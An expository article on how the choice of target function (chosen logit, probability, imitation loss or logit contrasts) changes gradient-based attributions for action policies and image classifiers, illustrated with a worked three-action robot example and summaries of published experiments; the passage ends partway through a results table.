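# The choice of target function in gradient-based attribution for action policies

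## What it means to attribute an action to its inputs

Gradient-based attribution methods are used to find which parts of a neural network's input affect its output. They compute a score for each input, such as a pixel, from the derivative of the output with respect to that input, which is how fast the output changes when the input changes by a tiny amount. Much of the early work concerned image classifiers, where the output of interest is usually the score of one class, such as "dog". Researchers now also apply these methods to action policies, the networks that select what a robot or a game player does next.

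Gradient-based attribution differentiates a number, called the target function, with respect to the input features. The resulting scores, one per feature, form an input attribution. For a classifier, the obvious target is the score of the class it predicts. Candidates for a policy include the score of the action it selected, the score of the action a human demonstrator took in the same situation, and the training error. Two attributions of the same decision can therefore differ because they use different targets, even when the policy, input and method are identical.

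### From observation to action

A policy maps an observation to an action. For an Atari game, the observation can be the last four video frames. *MAEA* (Jain, Tamarapalli et al., 2023) studies simulated household robots whose observations consist of the current camera image, an instruction in plain English and the robot's previous action. The previous action is informative because robots often repeat an action, such as moving forward, several times in a row.

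Pixels are already numbers, but the network has to replace each word or past action with an embedding, a learned list of numbers, and derivatives exist only with respect to that list. Attribution therefore gives a value for each number in the list, and researchers have to combine these values into one score per word. Jain and colleagues keep the largest absolute value, whereas Captum's *FAQ*, the help page of a software library for attribution, suggests adding the values up.

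From these inputs the network computes one raw score per available action, the logit. Softmax then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_m$ into probabilities:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Suppose the logits for "pick up", "move forward" and "turn left" are 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Under greedy selection, the policy takes the most likely action, so "pick up" is the chosen action. Some policies instead draw an action at random according to the probabilities. An action such as "pick up" also needs an object, so household policies may have a further output called the interaction mask, a pixel-by-pixel prediction of which object the robot will act on.

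Many such policies learn by imitation. An expert, either a person or a planning program, carries out the task, and the training data record what the expert did in each state. The imitation loss is the penalty for differing from that expert action. For a list of discrete actions it is normally the cross-entropy,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_e,$$

where $p_e$ is the probability the policy gives to the expert action $e$. In the example above the loss is about 0.41 if the expert also picked the object up, and about 1.41 if the expert moved forward. Robot arms, whose actions are continuous movements, usually train on the distance between the predicted and the demonstrated movement, or on a denoising loss, which penalises errors in removing noise that the training procedure has added to the demonstrated movement.

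### One backward pass, two kinds of gradient

The forward pass runs the network from inputs to outputs while the software records every operation. The backward pass goes through that record in reverse and applies the chain rule at each step, which yields the derivative of the final number with respect to anything that fed into it.

Training uses the derivatives with respect to the weights, the network's adjustable parameters. *Automatic Differentiation with torch.autograd* (2021), a tutorial from the deep-learning library PyTorch, explains that the inputs and the correct output stay fixed while the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Attribution instead uses the derivatives with respect to the inputs. It leaves the trained weights unchanged, so the policy stays the same.

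Training and attribution both compute the gradient of a target function. In training, that function is the loss, because the goal is to lower it, but attribution has no default target function.

### Four ways to turn gradients into scores

$F(x)$ denotes the target function, $x_i$ one input feature, and $s_i$ that feature's score. Four common methods differ in how they process the derivatives of $F$, but none of them determines which function to use as $F$.

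**Plain gradient saliency** goes back, for deep image classifiers, to Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*:

$$s_i = \left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

A high attribution score means that a small change in the input changes the target a lot. Taking the absolute value discards the sign, so the attribution score doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers an action's score.

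**Gradient times input** multiplies the derivative by the feature's own value:

$$s_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero. Jain and colleagues prefer it for policies because image and language features can differ greatly in size, which makes bare gradients hard to compare across them. But a feature whose value is zero always scores zero, even if the target is very sensitive to it.

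**Integrated gradients**, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, requires a baseline input $x'$, for instance an all-black image:

$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Integrated gradients accumulates the gradient along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$, and the scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" motivates the method with a function of one variable that rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so both of the simpler methods give the input no credit, even though it raised the output from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1 because the path from the baseline at 0 includes the interval where the function rises.

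**Grad-CAM**, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed for convolutional image networks, stops before it reaches the pixels. It works on the feature maps $A^k$ of a late layer, which are coarse grids that each respond to some visual pattern:

$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial F}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad \text{map} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k A^k\Big)$$

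Here $Z$ is the number of cells in a grid. The method weights each feature map by its average gradient, and ReLU sets negative totals to zero, so the resulting rough heat map shows only regions that favour the target. On the VGG image network, the map has only 14 by 14 cells.

All of these formulas apply to policies as well as classifiers. Selvaraju and colleagues point out that $F$ can be any differentiable output, including a word in a caption. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial that puts the pixel-level methods into one notation, uses the same symbol for either a logit or a softmax probability. A reader can therefore learn very little from a method's name about which number somebody differentiated.

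### Checking an attribution

It is tempting to judge a heat map by whether it looks sensible. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, give a good reason not to. They replaced the trained weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer from the top, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, as they should. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of the bird in the photograph was still visible after the researchers had scrambled several blocks of layers, largely because multiplying by the input stamps the picture onto the map. (The signs of the scores did change, which an absolute-value display hides.)

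The masking test checks an attribution more directly by hiding or scrambling the highest-ranked inputs, running the network again and measuring how much the output changes. If the ranking is right, the change should be large. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a version for images, which perturbs the top-ranked pixels and records the drop in the class score. They doubt this test because an image with scrambled patches is unlike anything in the training data, and the score may drop for that reason alone. The same problem applies to a policy that receives an image of a kitchen with a grey square where the mug was.

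A masking test also has its own target function, because someone must choose which output to measure. An attribution of the loss may do poorly in a test that tracks the chosen action's logit because the two targets differ, not because the attribution method is faulty.

### Why a backward pass needs a single number

A policy with $m$ actions and $n$ input features has $m \times n$ derivatives, one for each pair of logit and input. The table that holds them is the Jacobian $J$, with one row per action. A backward pass does not produce this table. It takes a list of $m$ numbers $v = (v_1, \dots, v_m)$, the output weights, and returns the Jacobian transposed times that list:

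$$J^\top v = \sum_{j=1}^{m} v_j \, \nabla_x z_j$$

The result has one entry per input and is the gradient of the single number $v_1 z_1 + \dots + v_m z_m$, with $v$ held constant. Setting $v$ to 1 for one action and 0 for the others gives that action's row of the Jacobian. Selvaraju and colleagues do this when they set the gradient to 1 for the class they want and to 0 for the rest. According to the documentation of JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, one such pass takes about three times as much computation as evaluating the function, and the full Jacobian takes one pass per output.

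The same scheme covers targets that are not simple sums of logits. If $F$ is the imitation loss, for example, the chain rule gives $\nabla_x F = J^\top v$, where the output weights are $v_j = \partial F / \partial z_j$. Choosing any target computed from the logits therefore amounts to choosing $v$.

TensorFlow's *Introduction to gradients and automatic differentiation* explains that when a programmer asks for the gradient of a whole output vector, the library returns the gradient of the sum of the outputs, which gives every output a weight of 1. In the guide's example, a variable feeds two outputs with derivatives 3 and 4, and the library returns 7. If the derivatives were 3 and −3, it would return 0, and the input would appear to have no effect on either output, although it affects both.

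PyTorch makes the user supply $v$ when there are several outputs because "there is no good default", according to a reply on its forum to the question *Why do we need to pass the gradient parameter*. This requirement is of limited help, because the quickest way to satisfy it is to pass a list of ones, as PyTorch's tutorial does. Captum is stricter and makes a user whose model returns a score for each of several classes name the one to explain. Anyone who wants a sum has to write a wrapper function that computes it.

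Published formulas can also leave the target unspecified. Adebayo and colleagues define a model as a function with one output per class, then write the gradient explanation as $\partial S / \partial x$, which they say has the same shape as the input. The shapes match only after someone picks a class or a set of weights over the classes. Most readers will assume the predicted class when the model is a classifier, but a similar assumption is much less safe for a policy.

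### The candidate targets

Other papers discuss the same choice under different names. *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018) calls it the "quantity of interest", and *Explaining by Removing* (2020), a survey of 26 methods that hide inputs instead of differentiating, calls it the "model behavior". The survey treats this choice as independent of how a method hides features and how it summarises the effect. For example, Occlusion and CXPlain both set features to zero, one at a time, and differ only in that Occlusion measures the effect on the prediction and CXPlain measures the effect on the loss.

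For a policy, these are the main candidates, with the question that each one appears to suit:

| Target function | What one would use it to find out |
|---|---|
| Score of the chosen action | Which inputs led the policy to act as it did? |
| Score of the expert action | Which inputs speak for what the demonstrator did? |
| Imitation loss | Which inputs account for the gap between policy and expert? |
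| All action scores together | Which inputs matter to the policy's output as a whole? |
| Difference between two actions' logits | Why this action and not that one? |
| Interaction mask | Which pixels determine the object the robot will act on? |

The contrast target is the difference between two logits. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, an ordinary explanation of an image classifier's output for a photograph of a sports car picked out features that cars have in common. When the target was the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible", the most influential unit responded to the region with the hard top, which distinguishes the two. *Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) uses the same kind of target in a language model to examine why the missing word in a sentence should be "is" instead of "are".

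The expert's score and the loss in the table both require a demonstration for the state in question, so they are unavailable for a robot working in someone's kitchen, where there are no demonstrations. Two other rows don't fully specify a target. "All action scores together" could mean their plain sum, the sum of their squares, or the average of separate attributions for each action. A mask has a value for every pixel, so it also needs output weights before a backward pass.

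## One decision computed with each target

A policy small enough to work out by hand shows how much attributions depend on the target. Suppose a household robot has three inputs: whether the camera shows a mug, whether the instruction contains the word "pick", and whether the robot's previous action was Forward. All three equal 1. The robot can go Forward, Pick up the mug or Stop, and each action's logit is a weighted sum of the inputs.

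| Action | Weight: mug visible | Weight: word "pick" | Weight: previous action Forward | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.665 |
| Pick | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.245 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |

The policy chooses Forward. The expert picked up the mug in the same state, so the imitation loss is $-\log 0.245$, or about 1.41.

In a linear policy, the derivative of a logit with respect to an input is the weight connecting them, so the weights above form the Jacobian. Each target's gradient is a weighted sum of the Jacobian's three rows, using the output weights in the second column below.

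| Target function | Output weights (Forward, Pick, Stop) | Mug visible | Word "pick" | Previous action Forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen logit | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert logit | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Chosen log-probability | (0.335, −0.245, −0.090) | −0.245 | −0.122 | 0.792 |
| Imitation loss | (0.665, −0.755, 0.090) | −0.755 | −0.378 | 1.708 |
| Pick minus Forward | (−1, 1, 0) | 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
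| Sum of logits | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The mug's score is zero, positive or negative depending on the target, and all of these values are correct. Changing the attribution method matters much less here. Gradient times input gives the same table because every input equals 1. Integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also gives the same scores for the plain combinations of logits. For the loss, it gives about (−0.70, −0.35, 1.36), with the same signs and ranking as in the table.

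### The two single logits

The chosen logit's gradient, (0, 0, 2), correctly shows that Forward's logit depends on the robot having just gone forward, and not on the mug or the instruction. But it misses the mug's effect on the decision, which was to make Forward less likely by raising Pick's logit. If the mug disappears, Pick's logit falls from 1 to 0 and Forward's probability rises from 0.665 to 0.787, while Forward's logit stays at 2.

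The gradient of the expert logit is (1, 0.5, −0.5). The mug and the word both support picking up, and the previous action counts slightly against it. The gradient leaves out the main reason Pick lost, which is that the previous action adds 2 to Forward. If that weight had been 0, Pick would have won by 1 to 0.

### From logits to probabilities

The logarithm of the softmax formula is $\log p_a = z_a - \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$ for any action $a$. Differentiating the last term gives an average of all the logit gradients, weighted by the probabilities:

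$$\nabla_x \log p_a = \nabla_x z_a - \sum_j p_j \nabla_x z_j$$

For the robot, this average is (0.245, 0.122, 1.208). Subtracting it from Forward's (0, 0, 2) leaves (−0.245, −0.122, 0.792). The mug and the word now have negative scores because both lower Forward's probability. The previous action's score drops from 2 to 0.792 because Forward itself makes up two thirds of the average.

*ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from explicit equations, states the same result as a condition. A feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's logit exceeds the probability-weighted average of its effects on all the classes' logits. An input can therefore raise an action's logit and still make the action less likely.

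An action's logit is easy to confuse with its probability. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) presents a family of attribution methods for language models, each of which runs one backward pass with a different direction in output space. The paper introduces one of these, Semantic Scope, as a way to find the words that contribute most to a target word's predicted probability, but the method differentiates that word's logit. Applied to Forward, Semantic Scope would give the mug a score of exactly zero, although the mug changes Forward's probability.

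The gradient of the probability itself differs from that of its logarithm only by a factor:

$$\nabla_x p_a = p_a \nabla_x \log p_a$$

For Forward, this gives (−0.163, −0.081, 0.527). The proportions are unchanged, so two plain-gradient maps of the same decision would look identical after rescaling each to its own maximum.

This no longer holds for integrated gradients, because the factor $p_a$ varies along the path from the baseline. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, applied integrated gradients to a language model's answers to 120 questions and compared how three targets ranked the words of the prompt. The rank correlation was 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability, even though the last two always rank the possible outputs in the same order. Some of this disagreement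 may be numerical error, since the model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks. In a separate test with the logit as target, the attributions missed the total change in the output by a median of 47 to 121 per cent, depending on the number of integration steps. The correlations are still low enough that a paper using integrated gradients should state which target it differentiated.

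### Contrasts between actions

A contrast target avoids part of this problem. The softmax denominator is the same for every action, so it cancels in a difference:

$$\log p_a - \log p_b = z_a - z_b$$

The contrast is the same with logits or log-probabilities, but different with probabilities. The gradient of Pick minus Forward is (1, 0.5, −2.5), so the mug and the word favour Pick over Forward, while the previous action strongly favours Forward. The −2.5 combines the 0.5 that the previous action subtracts from the Pick logit with the 2 that it adds to the Forward logit. These two effects appear separately in the single-logit rows.

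*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) defines this gradient for language models, to answer questions such as why the next word is "barking" and not "crying". It interprets an input word's score as its influence towards making "barking" more likely and "crying" less likely. That interpretation is slightly too strong when there are more than two options, because the score only describes the odds between the two being compared. Suppose the robot had a fourth input, currently 0, that indicates a finished task and has weights of 0 for Forward, 1 for Pick and 10 for Stop. Its score for Pick minus Forward would be +1. But its gradient is −0.145 for Pick's log-probability and −1.145 for Forward's, so a small increase in the input makes both actions less likely and Stop more likely.

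For a failed decision, the target can also be the wrong answer's logit minus the right answer's, which *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses for language models. The robot's scores are then (−1, −0.5, 2.5). They add up to 1, the gap between the two logits, so Forward is $e^1 \approx 2.7$ times as likely as Pick. The paper keeps only failures with a gap above 1, so it would exclude this one. One reason for the threshold is that running a model at lower numerical precision can shift the gap by about 0.5.

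Their harder problem was finding the right alternative. They required that swapping in the other token put the model back on a correct course, and between 17 and 41 per cent of the failures yielded a usable pair, depending on the benchmark. An imitation dataset already contains the alternative, the expert's action, although it need not be the only good one.

It is also possible to contrast an action with all of its rivals at once. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, subtract a weighted mix of the other logits, with weights that come from a softmax over those others alone:

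$$\alpha_s = \frac{e^{z_s}}{\sum_{k \neq a} e^{z_k}}$$

With Forward as $a$, Pick gets a weight of 0.731 and Stop 0.269, and the contrast has the gradient (−0.731, −0.366, 2.366). Wang and Wang prove that for gradient methods this is equivalent, up to scale, to differentiating the probability. Written for the log-probability, the relation is

$$\nabla_x \log p_a = (1 - p_a)\Big(\nabla_x z_a - \sum_{s \neq a} \alpha_s \nabla_x z_s\Big)$$

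and multiplying the scores above by $1 - 0.665$ does return (−0.245, −0.122, 0.792). So the log-probability is already a contrast, between the action and a blend of everything else the policy might have done.

### The imitation loss

The loss is $-\log p_e$, where $e$ is the expert action, so its gradient is that of the expert's log-probability with the sign reversed:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = \sum_j (p_j - t_j)\, \nabla_x z_j$$

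Here $t$ is the expert's one-hot vector, with a 1 for the expert action and 0 for every other. The output weights are the probabilities minus this vector, which for the robot means (0.665, 0.245, 0.090) minus (0, 1, 0), or (0.665, −0.755, 0.090). Applied to the three rows of the Jacobian:

$$0.665\,(0, 0, 2) - 0.755\,(1, 0.5, -0.5) + 0.090\,(0, 0, 0) = (-0.755, -0.378, 1.708)$$

A higher loss means worse imitation, so a positive score means that increasing the input makes imitation worse, and a negative score means the opposite. More evidence of a mug (negative score) would bring the robot closer to the expert, and a stronger signal that the robot had just moved forward (positive score) would take it further away.

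Jain and colleagues describe the loss as a target that shows what the agent should look at to imitate the expert better. In this example, however, the largest loss score, 1.708, belongs to the previous action, and the robot would do better to rely on that input less. In a display of absolute values, such as plain gradient saliency, the previous action will stand out, and a reader may well conclude that the robot should pay it more attention.

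Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, derive the same output weights for classifiers. They point out that a single logit's gradient cannot account for an input's effect on the loss, whereas the gradient of the correct class's probability can, since

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{p_e}\nabla_x p_e$$

Equation 18 in the paper has a misplaced minus sign. It equates the gradient of the probability with minus the gradient of $\exp(\mathcal{L})$, but the probability is $\exp(-\mathcal{L})$. The error changes the gradient's size but not its direction. For Pick and the mug, the printed formula gives 3.09, but the true derivative is 0.185.

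Training uses a different gradient, taken with respect to the weights instead of the inputs. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives the weight gradients of a linear softmax policy like this one. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to a weight is the input's value multiplied by the difference between the one-hot entry and the probability for that weight's action. All the robot's inputs equal 1, so the loss has the same derivative, −0.755, with respect to each of Pick's three weights. A training step would raise all three by the same amount, including the one on the previous action. The weight gradients therefore don't distinguish between the mug and the previous action, although the input gradients of the same loss have opposite signs for the two.

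### When the policy and the expert agree

If the expert had also gone forward, the loss would be $-\log p_F$, where $p_F$ is Forward's probability. Its gradient would be (0.245, 0.122, −0.792), which is the chosen log-probability's row with every sign reversed. The positive scores would belong to the mug and the word "pick", the two inputs that make the policy less certain of Forward.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, observed this pattern in an image classifier. They compute a loss between the predicted class and a second class to explain why the network chose one over the other. When they used the predicted class, "bull mastiff", for both, the map for a photograph of a dog and a cat highlighted the cat. They interpret such regions as limiting the network's confidence in its prediction. Someone who expected the loss to show evidence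 for "bull mastiff" would mistake the cat for such evidence.

The size of the scores also depends on how confident the policy is. By the formula for the log-probability, the loss gradient contains the factor $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability of the action on which policy and expert agree. To see this factor on its own, one can add a constant to Forward's logit, which leaves the gradient of every logit as it was:

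| Constant added to Forward's logit | Forward's probability | Loss gradient (mug, word, previous action) | Chosen logit's gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.665 | (0.245, 0.122, −0.792) | (0, 0, 2) |
| 3 | 0.976 | (0.018, 0.009, −0.058) | (0, 0, 2) |
| 6 | 0.999 | (0.0009, 0.0005, −0.0029) | (0, 0, 2) |

The loss gradient is nearly 270 times smaller in the last row than in the first, though the policy uses its inputs in the same way. The constant does not affect the relative weights of Pick and Stop, so the proportions between the scores are the same in every row. A heat map of one decision, rescaled to its own maximum, would therefore look the same in all three rows.

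When raw scores are averaged over an episode, the steps where the policy was confident contribute almost nothing, so the average mostly describes the steps where it was uncertain. A researcher may want that, but it doesn't summarize how the policy usually acts.

*GAUGE* (2026), which scores pieces of evidence for classifiers that must cope with missing kinds of input, avoids the loss for this reason. Its appendix compares the cross-entropy on the model's predicted class with that class's logit, and finds that the cross-entropy can underestimate informative evidence as the softmax saturates. The factor doesn't arise with the logit, whose output weights are constant, but the logit leaves out rival actions, as in the robot example. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the same factor for gradients with respect to a language model's weights,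 which it uses to trace answers back to training documents.

### When they disagree

In the original case, where the expert picked up the mug, the loss gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L} = -(1 - p_e)\,\nabla_x z_e + \sum_{j \neq e} p_j\, \nabla_x z_j$$

One part concerns what would raise the expert action's logit, and the other concerns what holds up the alternatives. For the robot they come to:

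| Part of the loss gradient | Mug visible | Word "pick" | Previous action Forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the expert action, Pick | −0.755 | −0.378 | 0.378 |
| From Forward and Stop | 0 | 0 | 1.330 |
| Total | −0.755 | −0.378 | 1.708 |

Most of the previous action's score comes from its support for Forward, and the rest from its effect against Pick. This split can't be determined from the total alone, because another policy could have the same three probabilities and the same loss gradient with different weights. Given suitable constants in the logits, the weight from the previous action could be 0 to Forward and −2.26 to Pick, so that the previous action would only suppress Pick. The chosen logit's gradient distinguishes the two policies, since it gives the previous action a score of 2 in the first and 0 in the second.

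*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026), a paper on which components of a language model retrieve information, splits the loss gradient into the same two parts and describes the correct token's part as dominant. For the robot, the other part is larger. The output weights alone don't determine which part is larger, because the alternatives' probabilities always add up to $1 - p_e$, the size of the expert action's weight. A language model may spread that probability over thousands of tokens whose gradients partly cancel. Far less cancellation is possible in a policy with three actions and one strong favourite, so it is unsafe to treat its loss gradient as the expert action's gradient with the sign reversed.

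### The sum of the logits

The sum of the logits has the gradient (1, 0.5, 1.5), which is hard to connect to any decision. The previous action gets 1.5 because it adds 2 to the Forward logit and subtracts 0.5 from the Pick logit. An input that raised every logit equally would get a high score even though it left the probabilities unchanged. Summing the probabilities is no better, because they always add up to 1 and so the gradient is zero for every input.

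### Hiding the previous action

A masking test shows how well these gradients predict a real change. Setting the previous action to 0 changes the logits to 0, 1.5 and 0, and the robot picks up the mug. Pick's lead over Forward goes from −1 to 1.5, matching the change of 2.5 that the contrast row predicts. The loss falls from 1.41 to 0.37, a drop of 1.04 rather than the predicted 1.71, because the slope of the loss changes as the probabilities shift. The sum of the logits falls by 1.5, exactly as its gradient predicts, but that gradient does not show that the robot would switch to picking up the mug.

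## Logits or probabilities: evidence from image classifiers

Once the action to explain has been chosen, the target can still be its logit, its probability or its log-probability. For the robot's choice of Forward, whether the mug received any attribution at all depended on which target was used. Most of the controlled evidence on the choice of target comes from image classifiers, which turn one logit per class into probabilities with the same softmax that a discrete policy uses for its actions.

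### A shared function that softmax cancels

Adding the same number to every logit multiplies the numerator and the denominator of softmax by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that this number may depend on the input. For any function $g(x)$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(z + g) = \mathrm{softmax}(z), \qquad \nabla_x (z_j + g) = \nabla_x z_j + \nabla_x g$$

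Two networks can therefore give identical probabilities for every input, and have the same loss, while their logit gradients differ by an arbitrary amount.

Suppose the robot has a fourth input, image brightness, which equals 1 and has a weight of 3 for all three actions. The logits rise from 2, 1 and 0 to 5, 4 and 3, but the probabilities stay at 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

| Target function | Mug visible | Word "pick" | Previous action Forward | Brightness |
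|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen logit | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Chosen probability | −0.163 | −0.081 | 0.527 | 0 |
| Imitation loss | −0.755 | −0.378 | 1.708 | 0 |
| Pick minus Forward | 1 | 0.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

Brightness now ranks first when the target is the chosen logit, although changing the brightness could not alter what the robot does. A shared function contributes its own gradient multiplied by the sum of the output weights. That sum is 0 for a probability, a log-probability, the loss or a difference between two logits, which explains the zeros in the other rows. It is 1 for a single logit. For the sum of the robot's three logits it is 3, which would give brightness a score of 9.

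Gradient times input and integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline also give brightness a score of 3 when the target is the chosen logit. A masking test that tracks the logit would confirm this misleading ranking, because hiding the brightness lowers Forward's logit from 5 to 2, more than hiding any other input does. Srinivas and Fleuret recommend tracking the probability or the accuracy instead.

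They conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own". That is slightly too strong, since the gradient correctly describes the network's logit. But the gradient mixes influences on the decision with influences that cancel out, and the map doesn't show which are which.

They add in an appendix that loss gradients aren't fully reliable either. Adding a tiny, rapid ripple $\epsilon \sin(mx)$ to the loss changes its value by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its gradient enormously. This objection is weaker because it applies only if the network's predictions really do ripple, whereas the shift in the logits leaves the predictions unchanged.

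### Why logit maps often look sensible

If logit gradients can be arbitrary, it is odd that they so often highlight the object in the picture. Srinivas and Fleuret propose that a classifier contains an implicit model of what each class looks like. One can treat $e^{z_i(x)}$ as an unnormalised probability density over images of class $i$, and the logit gradient is then

$$\nabla_x z_i(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i)$$

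If this implicit density resembles the real distribution of dog photographs, the gradient of the "dog" logit shows which pixel changes would make the image a more typical dog photograph. A map of this gradient would look sensible even if the classifier used other features to tell dogs from cats.

To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. One version had an extra training term, score matching, that pulls the implicit density towards the real one, another had a term that pushes it away, and a third had a penalty on large gradients. To see how good each implicit density was, they generated images by following the logit gradient uphill from random inputs, then checked whether a separate classifier could recognise them.

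| Training | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 (%) | Generated images recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01 | 59.47 |
| Density pushed away from the data | 74.87 | 16.40 |
| Penalty on large gradients | 76.60 | 80.07 |
| Score matching | 72.20 | 72.75 |

They then replaced the pixels that each network's gradients ranked lowest with the image's mean value and measured the remaining accuracy. The score-matched network and the one with the gradient penalty did best, and the network with the worsened density did worst. The pattern was the same on CIFAR-10.

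A second version of the test used the gradients of all four networks to choose which pixels to remove for the ordinary network. The gradients of the score-matched and gradient-penalised networks identified the ordinary network's unimportant pixels better than its own gradients did. This makes sense if the maps mostly show where the object is, but it would be strange if they explained one particular network's reasoning.

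The experiments support the density explanation but don't settle it. The gradient penalty produced more recognisable images than score matching, although it doesn't train the density directly, so smoother gradients may explain part of the result. The paper also doesn't explain why ordinary training would produce a good implicit density. It recommends avoiding logit gradients, or using them only with networks trained with score matching or the gradient penalty.

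Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) revised this account in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* They argue that a gradient looks sensible when it stays within the part of the image that distinguishes the classes (the "signal") and ignores the rest (the "distractor"). In their experiments, networks trained to withstand small input changes had such gradients, until too much robustness reduced accuracy. Ordinary networks mostly did not, so there may be less to explain than the 2020 paper assumed.

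Their proof concerns an ideal classifier, one that knows the true densities:

$$\nabla_x \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla_x \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla_x \log p(x \mid j)$$

A distractor, such as a background unrelated to the class, contributes equally to every density, so it cancels in the difference. This is an argument for log-probabilities, but the paper's experiments don't test it because they use gradients taken before the softmax. On CIFAR-10, they sum the gradients of all the classes.

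### A network altered to mislead

Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, built a shared function into a real network. They took VGG19, an image classifier trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, and added up the activations in the top-left cell of its last pooling layer. They multiplied the total by 10 and added it to every logit:

$$z_i' = z_i + 10\sum_k A^k_{00}$$

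The predictions stayed the same for every image, but Grad-CAM maps computed from the logits highlighted the top-left corner, whether the class was a soccer ball, a maze or a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities did not change.

Further training would not remove the added term, because the loss depends only on the probabilities and its derivative with respect to that term is therefore zero. Accuracy also depends only on the probabilities, so a user who checks only accuracy would not notice the change.

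The demonstration uses a few images and a deliberate alteration. Lerma and Lucas think the problem could also arise unintentionally, but they don't show a case. There is some reason to think it is usually small in classifiers with many classes. The loss's gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so a step of plain gradient descent doesn't change the average of the last layer's weight vectors. With 1,000 classes and randomly initialised weights, that average starts close to zero.

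A replication of Wang and Wang's class contrasts offers indirect evidence. In *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) compared ordinary Grad-CAM maps with maps from which they had subtracted the average of all the other classes' maps. The two kinds of map were extremely similar on a network fine-tuned to recognise 200 bird species. They attribute the similarity to the tiny weight that each other class receives. But a function shared by all the classes would appear in all 199 of the other maps, so their average would contain it in full and subtracting that average would remove it. The similarity therefore suggests that this network had little shared function to remove.

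### Subtracting the rivals

The same replication indicates that the more practical problem with logits is that they leave out the close competitors. Eriksson and colleagues took nine ImageNet classifiers and changed each pixel by up to 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction of the target function's gradient. Using the logit, or the logit minus the average of the others, raised the logit. To raise the probability and the accuracy, they had to subtract either the strongest competing logit or Wang and Wang's weighted average of the competing logits, which gives the most weight to the most likely classes.

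Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, proves what this subtraction does to a Grad-CAM map. Let $E_c$ be the map for class $c$ computed from its logit, before the ReLU step. The map computed from the probability is then

$$E_c^{\text{post}} = p_c \sum_{k \neq c} p_k\,(E_c - E_k)$$

It is a weighted sum of the differences between the class's own map and each rival's map. A shared function adds the same term to every map, so it cancels in each difference. For the robot's Forward action, the weights would be 0.163 for the difference from Pick and 0.060 for the difference from Stop.

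Cai illustrates the theorem with a photograph of a tiger cat and a boxer dog. The logit map for "tiger cat" also highlighted the dog, but the probability map did not, because the "boxer" map had been subtracted from it. *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018) had found a similar problem in layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes shares of an output back through the layers. For a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the maps for the two classes were almost the same until the method contrasted the classes.

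Eriksson and colleagues also measured the benefit. They took bird photographs for which the second most likely species had a probability above 0.1, and blurred everything except the regions that a Grad-CAM map marked as positive for one of the top two species. The figures below give that species' average share of the two species' combined probability.

| Species explained | Whole image | Regions from the logit map | Regions from the probability map |
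|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
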